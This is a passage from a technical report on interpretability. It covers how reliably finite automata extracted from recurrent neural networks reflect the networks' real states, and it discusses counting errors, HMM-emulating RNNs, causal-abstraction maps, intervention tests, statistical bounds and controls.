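This happens because the LSTM's gates come close to 0 and 1 but don't reach them. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes up by 0.99 for each `a` and down by 0.98 for each `b`. After 98 `a`s, it takes 99 `b`s to return to zero. On short strings the difference is too small to matter.

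A forget gate slightly below 1 causes the opposite error, because the count loses a small fraction of its value at every step. Suppose f is 0.9999 and everything else is exact. After 10 `a`s and 10 `b`s, the count is off by 0.01. With 500 `a`s, the count reaches zero after about 476 `b`s, 24 too early.

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, observed errors of this kind. They trained networks with a single recurrent unit on balanced strings of up to 50 brackets, ten networks for each of three types, and tested them on 100 strings of length 1,000. One ReLU network got four strings right, and the other 29 networks got none. They also fed snapshots of the networks 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones:

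| Network | Average first error on strings of length 1,000 | Where most errors began with 500 opening and 500 closing brackets |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | position 917 | shortly before the end |
| ReLU | position 872 | at the end, sometimes earlier |
| GRU | position 473 | soon after the first closing bracket |

The LSTM pattern fits a leaking counter, and the GRU pattern fits steps that are larger when the count is high. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reported perfect accuracy for single-unit LSTMs, and El-Naggar and colleagues found nearly the same for strings of up to 100 brackets. Testing an extraction only on strings of that length would therefore not reveal the counting error.

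Weiss and colleagues had expected saturated gates to be relatively easy to reach, but El-Naggar and colleagues, in what they describe as a cursory inspection, found them in only a few networks. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) offer a reason in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. They built an LSTM by hand that counts exactly, using weights of 127 or more to saturate the gates, and compared it with LSTMs of the same size trained in 3,360 configurations. The best trained LSTM, trained with n up to 21, was correct up to n = 72 but began to accept strings with one `b` too few at n = 73.

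The usual penalties on large weights add heavily to the loss of the hand-built network, which counts exactly. Without a penalty, training can still reach a slightly lower loss than exact counting does (0.357 against 0.358) by fitting chance patterns in the training sample. When Lan and colleagues instead penalized the number of bits needed to write the weights down, the exact counter scored best among networks with similar weights, but gradient descent can't minimize that quantity. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) had already used the same kind of objective in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* to obtain small networks that they could prove correct for every input.

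Ordinary training sometimes produces accurate counters. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) describes an LSTM whose gates could also read the cell state. It was trained on n up to 10 and still worked for n above 10,000. Its cell state changed by a constant amount, about 0.4, with each symbol. This was the most successful of several runs, so it doesn't show what training typically produces.

Even an exact counter doesn't meet Casey's condition for a robust finite machine. Unlike the one-number parity network, which pulls a disturbed state back, a counter with f = 1 keeps every disturbance. If noise can move the count by 0.01 after each symbol, 50 moves in the same direction would put it halfway to the next whole number.

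### Imitating a machine that jumps at random

In the second case, the network receives no input symbols. A hidden Markov model (HMM) has a few hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on its current state, then stays in that state or moves to another with fixed probabilities. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to produce the same kinds of sequences as an HMM, then examined how the networks produced them.

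The analysed networks had 150 ReLU units and received only random noise as input, with 100 fresh numbers at every step. The output layer turned the hidden state into probabilities for three symbols. Because no single sequence is correct, the training loss paired batches of generated sequences with batches from the HMM and measured how far apart the pairs were.

Four of the HMMs were chains with 2 to 5 states. One end of the chain mostly emitted symbol 1, the other end mostly symbol 3, and the states in between emitted mixtures. Of the other two HMMs, one had three states that were all connected to each other, and the other had four states in a ring.

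Torre and colleagues report that the networks matched their HMMs on four measures: the distance between paired sequences, the frequency of each transition between symbols, the overall frequency of each symbol, and how often the output changed. With enough noise inputs, the distance between paired sequences came close to that between two batches from the HMM itself. The researchers kept only the training runs that converged, and convergence became less reliable as the number of HMM states grew.

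One might expect a network like this to have one stable resting point per HMM state, with noise knocking it from one to another. Torre and colleagues found something else:

| HMM | States in the HMM | Resting points without noise | Structure with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| chain | 2 | 1 | one closed orbit with two slow regions |
| chain | 3, 4 or 5 | 1 | an orbit with no additional slow regions |
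| all connected | 3 | 1 | three orbits, each joining two slow regions |
| ring | 4 | 1 | several orbits, each joining two slow regions |

Without noise, the hidden state always converged to the same point. With noise, it circled in one direction, moving slowly through regions with different output probabilities and quickly between them. The orbit grew with the variance of the noise. For longer chains, the network changed how the output layer mapped the orbit to outputs instead of adding slow regions. A five-state HMM can therefore describe the outputs of a network that has only two slow regions.

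The outputs may not need all five states either, because the middle states of the chain emit mixtures of what the end states emit. A smaller HMM might fit the sequences nearly as well. Fitting one would show how much of the mismatch comes from the network and how much comes from the teacher having more states than its outputs need.

### The units that trigger a jump

In the network trained on the two-state chain, two groups of three units start the transitions, one group for each direction. Torre and colleagues call them *kick neurons*. While the hidden state stays in a slow region, the input to the relevant group is well below zero, so its units' ReLU output is 0. As the state drifts towards the edge of the region, their input approaches zero, and a little noise can switch them on. The units in a group excite each other and inhibit the other group, so once they are active, the state moves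 to the other region almost regardless of further noise. Two larger groups of units accumulate the noise and pass it to the kick neurons.

Torre and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the running network, using the same starting points and noise in every run. When they silenced the kick neurons, or cut off the noise reaching them through the larger groups, the state stayed in its current region. When they doubled either the kick neurons' activity or that noise input, the state overshot the other region. Changing units outside these groups left the switching intact. This is much stronger evidence about the mechanism than a plot of clusters, though the HMMs were small and symmetric.

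A two-state machine extracted from this network would probably reproduce the output statistics well, and its two states would correspond to real regions, but it could still be wrong about when the jumps happen. The two-state HMM has a 5% chance of leaving its current state at every step, however long it has been there. The network has to drift to the edge of a region before it jumps, so a jump should be less likely just after it arrives. Torre and colleagues do describe the switching as "quasi-periodic", which an HMM's jumps are not. A histogram of how long the network stays in each region would reveal this difference, but average symbol frequencies and rates of change wouldn't.

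### Warning signs

As with CrySSMEx, extracting again from longer strings can show whether the number of states keeps growing. The rate of growth can help identify its cause, since Merrill's analysis implies that on strings of length n, k counters give at most about nᵏ states, whereas a network that stores its whole input can have 2ⁿ. Scattered errors also add states, but irregularly, while a counter adds the same piece repeatedly. A number that levels off is weaker evidence for a finite machine than it seems, because a GRU that counts within a limited range will also eventually stop adding states.

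Plotting the full hidden state, including the cell state, can reveal a continuous variable. When the network reads the same symbol repeatedly, a state held by an attractor moves less and less, as in the parity network on a run of 0s, while a counter keeps moving along a line in equal steps. Neither clusters nor a lattice will fit a continuous variable whose values are unevenly spaced, such as the quantities that Michaud and colleagues blame for MIPS's failures on the majority tasks.

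States held by attractors stay in place when the noise driving a network is reduced or removed. In Torre and colleagues' networks, the slow regions instead disappear, leaving a single resting point. A machine extracted from one of these networks is valid only for the noise level at which the hidden states were recorded.

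## Testing whether the extracted states are the network's own

If a network's outputs exactly match those of a minimal DFA, a map from the network's hidden states to the DFA's states must exist, so finding one is not evidence about the inside of the network. A useful test needs a further requirement, such as that the map be simple, work on new strings, or predict the effect of altering the hidden state.

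### Decoding the DFA's state

The weakest test is to fit a decoder that predicts the DFA's state from the hidden vector. Michalenko and colleagues tried two linear decoders (logistic regression and a linear support vector machine) and two nonlinear ones (a support vector machine with curved boundaries and small feedforward networks). None was very accurate.

A decoder can identify most states correctly and still get the transitions wrong, so Michalenko and colleagues also measured *transitional accuracy*. They decode the current hidden vector, move the DFA one step from the decoded state, and compare the result with the state decoded from the network's next hidden vector. This checks the second condition of a state map on recorded strings. Transitional accuracy means little without ordinary accuracy, because if the DFA has a rejecting state with no way out, a decoder that always outputs that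 state scores 100%.

To find the coarser "superstates", they tried merging every pair of DFA states, kept the merge that gave the highest decoding accuracy, and repeated this until two states were left. Accuracy always rises as states merge, reaching 100% when only one is left, so they compared their merges with random ones. Theirs reached 90% accuracy with fewer merges. But a procedure that picks merges by accuracy should beat random merging whenever the decoder confuses some pairs more than others, so the comparison doesn't show that the network itself had merged those pairs.

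Better evidence comes from a very large nonlinear decoder, which never reached zero error even on the vectors used to fit it. Unless this is just a fitting problem, vectors for different DFA states must lie extremely close together. The training data may explain how such a network could still classify its strings correctly. Each network was trained on 1,000 strings, and every rejected string was an accepted one with its characters swapped or shuffled. A network trained on email addresses therefore had no training strings without an @ sign. In the DFA for that language, the first merges joined states that loop on the same letters at different places in the address. The network may not have learned a distinction that its data hardly ever required. If so, the superstates are real, but the network hasn't learned the whole language.

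Muškardin and colleagues got much better results from better-trained networks. They used 50,000 training strings per language and aimed for perfect validation accuracy for three epochs in a row. Logistic regression then separated the hidden vectors by DFA state without error in 1,235 of 1,350 networks (91%). Linear discriminant analysis, a simpler linear method, did so in 74%. These figures measure how well the boundaries fit the recorded vectors, not how well they would separate vectors from new strings.

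Even a perfect decoder only shows that the DFA's state can be computed from the hidden vector. The contrived parity network that just stores its input passes this test if the decoder is allowed to count the 1s in the stored input, because the decoder then computes the parity itself.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that intervention alone can't show that the extracted states are the network's own if the map between them and the network's hidden states can be arbitrarily complicated.

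*Causal abstraction* is a framework for testing claims that a network implements an algorithm. It represents the algorithm as a graph of intermediate values, such as whether the first two inputs are equal. An *alignment map* is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's values. To test the map, researchers run the network on an input, overwrite the coordinates for some value with those from another input, convert back to activations and let the network finish. The output should match what the algorithm gives when the same value is overwritten. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of trials in which the outputs match.

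The theorem says that for any algorithm and any network, some alignment map passes this test perfectly, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings are;
- no layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations;
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's values in the right order, with at least one unused unit per layer;
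- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof builds the map as a lookup table. Since the activations identify the input, the map can calculate the algorithm's value from the input and put it in one coordinate, while the other coordinates keep a record of the input. After a swap, the coordinates contradict each other. The map then sends each contradictory combination to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. Such activations must exist by the third assumption. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this is a kind of extreme overfitting.

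Their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. In one task, a small feedforward network takes four vectors and outputs whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both equalities fits the early layers well but the third layer badly. With nonlinear maps, it fits every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer suggests which layers compute the equalities. The most complex maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights.

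The other main task uses Pythia language models, which have to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn this, yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect on untrained models. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

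The maps sometimes failed. An algorithm that copies the first of the four vectors stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the state maps in this report. It covers layered networks without loops and allows a different map for each layer, whereas a state map must use the same function at every step. The one-number parity network also breaks the second assumption, because `00` and `11` lead to the same hidden state. But the general lesson still applies. If the map is powerful enough, a good score may reflect the map rather than the network.

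### Which maps to allow

Allowing only linear maps may be only a partial remedy. In the largest Pythia model tested, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own skill during training, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start. This suggests that linear maps better reflect what the network itself has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say that they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did, so they too may learn part of the task themselves.

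A more basic objection is that networks don't have to store information linearly. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied GRUs that read a sequence and then reproduce it. They trained a rotation of the hidden state so that each position in the sequence would have its own set of dimensions. Swapping one position's set between two runs should then change exactly one item in the output. They concluded that linear maps don't capture everything these networks store.

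Redundant states create the same problem for automata. Suppose a parity network has three clusters along a line, with the outer two for *even* and the middle one for *odd*. No linear boundary separates even from odd, although the clusters could be valid states with consistent transitions. A map that assigns each vector to the nearest of three centres would separate them. For automaton extraction, nearest-centre maps with a reported number of centres seem a better restriction than linear maps. The number of centres measures the map's complexity, and readers can see when it is suspiciously close to the number of recorded vectors.

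The philosophical paper *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem and keeps the permissive definition of implementing an algorithm, but denies that every implementation explains something. It judges whether a map is explanatory by whether it helps to predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, if a child compares shapes and faces by first judging "same" or "different" for each pair, that account should also predict how the child handles pairs of arrows. The paper expects the right restriction on maps to differ between kinds of system and task.

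A result from Sutter and colleagues supports this. Nonlinear maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that did not occur in the training sentences. The same maps had done well on unseen sentences with familiar names, so a random split of the data isn't a demanding enough test.

### Replacing the whole hidden state

Swapping an RNN's hidden states between prefixes looks like a causal experiment but tests only the network's outputs. It involves running the network on one prefix, replacing its hidden state with the state it reached after another, and checking that it continues as the automaton predicts.

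Suppose the hidden state h, reached after prefix v, replaces the hidden state of a run that has just read prefix u. The network's later outputs depend only on h and the remaining symbols z, so they match those of an ordinary run on vz. The automaton's prediction after the swap is also the same as its prediction for vz. The network and the automaton therefore agree after the swap if and only if they agree on vz, which can be checked without access to the hidden states.

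In the one-number parity network, the hidden state is 0.949 after `001` and −0.949 after `011`. Replacing 0.949 with −0.949 after `001` and then feeding in a `1` gives a hidden state of 0.956, so the network outputs 1. The ordinary run on `0111` also ends at 0.956.

The argument requires swapping the entire hidden state. In an LSTM, copying only the vector h may create a combination of h and cell state that no string produces. If an LSTM counts `a`s in its cell state, copying only h should leave the count unchanged, while copying the cell state should change how many `b`s the network predicts. That difference would be evidence of where the count is stored.

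### Moving and disturbing the state

An informative intervention has to put the network into a state that ordinary strings don't produce, for example by moving the hidden vector to the centre of its cluster. *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* (2018) does a small part of this by labelling an extracted state as accepting if the network classifies the cluster's centre as positive. A fuller test would start the network at the centre, feed it symbols, and compare all its later outputs with the automaton's.

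This test distinguishes the one-number parity network from the network that only stores its input, although the two agree on every string. The centres are the average hidden states for *even* and for *odd* over all strings of two or three symbols. In the one-number network, the averages are −0.936 and 0.936, and no string produces either value exactly. In the storing network, both averages are 5/12.

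| Intervention | DFA's prediction | One-number network | Storing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole state from `011`, read `1` | 1 | 0.956, output 1 | 0.875, output 1 |
| Move to the *even* centre, read `1` | 1 | 0.954, output 1 | 17/24 |
| Move to the *odd* centre, read `1` | 0 | −0.954, output 0 | 17/24 |
| Add 1/128 to the state after `011` | 0 | −0.941, output 0 | 0.758, output 1 |

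Both networks pass the first test, as they must. In the next two, the storing network is in the same state both times, so it can't give the two different answers the DFA predicts. Its output isn't defined there, because 17/24 has infinitely many 1s in binary. In the last test, adding 1/128 puts one more 1 into the binary expansion, which makes the answer wrong.

A sensible size for the disturbance is the typical distance between vectors in the same cluster. A much smaller disturbance hardly tests anything, and a large enough one will make any network fail. Passing at this scale shows that the automaton's description holds throughout a region, as in Casey's theorem, and not just at the points that the recorded strings reached.

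### Changing part of the state

Replacing only some of the hidden values can test a more detailed claim, for example that the network tracks two things separately. Take grammar 5, which accepts an even number of 0s together with an even number of 1s. A network with two hidden numbers, p and r, can solve it by using the one-number parity network twice:

- On a `0`, p becomes tanh(−2p) and r becomes tanh(2r).
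- On a `1`, p becomes tanh(2p) and r becomes tanh(−2r).

The numbers p and r both start at −0.5, and the network accepts when both are negative. The sign of p tracks the 0s and the sign of r tracks the 1s.

After `0`, the state is (0.762, −0.762), and after `1` it is (−0.762, 0.762). Now copy only p from the second run into the first, which gives (−0.762, −0.762). If p alone tracks the 0s, the network should now behave as if both counts were even:

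| Step | Hidden state | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the swap | (−0.762, −0.762) | accept | accept |
| Read `0` | (0.909, −0.909) | reject | reject |
| Read `0` | (−0.949, −0.949) | accept | accept |

No string leads to (−0.762, −0.762). Values of that size occur only after a single symbol, when exactly one of the two counts is odd. The network's outputs on ordinary strings therefore didn't already determine the result.

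A failure would be harder to interpret. A network could store the four states of grammar 5 as four clusters at unrelated positions, with no separate part for each parity. It would probably fail this test even though the four states are its own, so the failure would refute only the claim that it stores the two parities separately. The same kind of swap could show whether the binary adder from which Michaud and colleagues extracted a program stores a separate carry bit.

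If the DFA's states have no natural parts, one can swap the values of some units between two vectors from the same cluster, which should change nothing according to the DFA. Two vectors that share only a DFA state are not suitable, because they may come from different redundant clusters, and mixing them can produce a vector that belongs to neither.

### How many interventions are enough

Researchers often run a few thousand interventions and report one percentage. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats that percentage as an estimate and puts error bounds on it. Researchers must first specify how to draw the inputs and interventions. The percentage then estimates the average score over all such draws, where each score lies between 0 and 1. In a parity test, the score could be 1 if the network's next ten outputs all match the DFA's and 0 otherwise.

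If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, the estimate is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, this requires 738 tests, and for a margin of 1 point it requires 18,445. If each test is a pass or a fail, exact binomial bounds are much tighter when the pass rate is near 100%. For example, 299 passes in a row give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

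These bounds are not valid if a researcher watches the results and stops testing when they look good. To allow this, Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, which hold for every number of tests simultaneously. A simple version spreads the permitted 5% chance of error over all possible stopping points. After 5,000 tests, its margin is 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 when the number of tests is fixed in advance.

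A better version is based on betting. For each candidate value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler bets that the results will average something else. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20, so the method rules out every m against which the gambler reaches that multiple. The bounds narrow quickly when the results vary little. In one experiment on a compressed image classifier, the betting method needed 64 tests to confirm a fidelity of at least 90%, while the simpler sequence needed 1,141.

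Researchers also search for failures, for instance by testing vectors near the boundary of a cluster, which biases a plain average of the results. Asiaee corrects the bias by giving less weight to interventions that the search makes more common, and keeps a fixed share of draws from the original distribution so that no weight becomes too large. The search helps find failures but can slow confirmation. For the same compressed classifier, it raised the number of tests from 64 to 131.

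The choice of interventions can matter more than the statistics. That classifier's fidelity was 99% when each test swapped about a tenth of its retained units and 69% when each test swapped half. For an RNN, the size of the noise or the share of replaced units would matter in the same way, so a fidelity figure reported without them means almost nothing.

Reporting the best of several partitions also requires a correction. Wang and colleagues tried 13 values of K for each network. Dividing the 5% error allowance by 13 raises the required number of consecutive passes from 299 to 554.

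Asiaee tested the method on image classifiers and GPT-2, not on RNNs, but the mathematics requires only a bounded score. The method can't show that the score measures the right thing. For example, a tight bound for whole-state replacement would still only be a bound on how closely the outputs match.

### Controls

A good score is stronger evidence if the same test gives a bad score on a control that should fail. The easiest control is an *untrained network* of the same design, because its hidden states can form tidy clusters that reflect only the last few input symbols.

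Grammar 4, which forbids `000`, shows how misleading those clusters can be. Until `000` occurs, the DFA's state is the number of 0s at the end of the string (none, one or two). The untrained one-number network with four clusters separates strings ending in `11`, `01`, `10` and `00`. A decoder with two thresholds on that number can therefore recover the DFA's state with 100% accuracy on accepted strings of two or more symbols, even though the network has learned nothing. The decoder fails only after a `000`, because the network's state soon stops reflecting it, so tests on this grammar need many strings that continue after the forbidden pattern.

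*Shuffled labels* measure how much the decoder can memorise. Sutter and colleagues point to Hewitt and Liang, who proposed a control for this in 2019. For RNNs, the result depends on how the labels are shuffled. If each vector gets its own random label, a linear decoder will fail once there are many more vectors than hidden units, so the real labels will easily score higher. But if the vectors form 30 tight clusters in a 100-dimensional space, a linear decoder can fit any assignment of labels to clusters, unless the clusters are arranged in a special way. Shuffling the labels by cluster, so that all vectors in a cluster share one, would reveal this, and the real labels might score no better than the shuffled ones.

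Transitional accuracy can break such a tie. The decoder can fit any labels, but randomly assigned labels will rarely agree with the DFA's transitions, because the network's updates determine which cluster follows which.

*Strings longer than those in training* can test whether the map describes a lasting mechanism. One fits the map on short strings, freezes it, and applies it to strings of 100 symbols or more. Muškardin and colleagues report that when a network stayed accurate on strings of 100 to 200 symbols, its clusters mixed DFA states no more than before. A drifting counter or a slowly decaying state should fail this test. To tell whether the map or the network has failed, one records where the decoder first goes wrong and whether the network's output goes wrong at the same point. If the output stays correct while the decoder fails, the network is probably using something other than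 the proposed states.

The most demanding control is a *rival automaton of equal size*. For parity, one rival has two states that record whether the last symbol was a `1`. In the storing network, the last symbol determines whether the hidden state is at least one half, so a linear decoder recovers the rival's state perfectly but fails to recover parity. In the one-number network, no decoder can recover the rival's state, because `00` and `11` end in different symbols but lead to the same hidden state.

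This rival gives the wrong outputs for parity, so output tests would reject it. Rivals that give the same outputs as the parity machine are more informative. They must have redundant states. Examples are the modulo-4 parity machine and a four-state machine that tracks parity together with the last symbol. If a network's hidden states map cleanly onto one of these two machines but not the other, we learn something about the network that we couldn't learn from its outputs.
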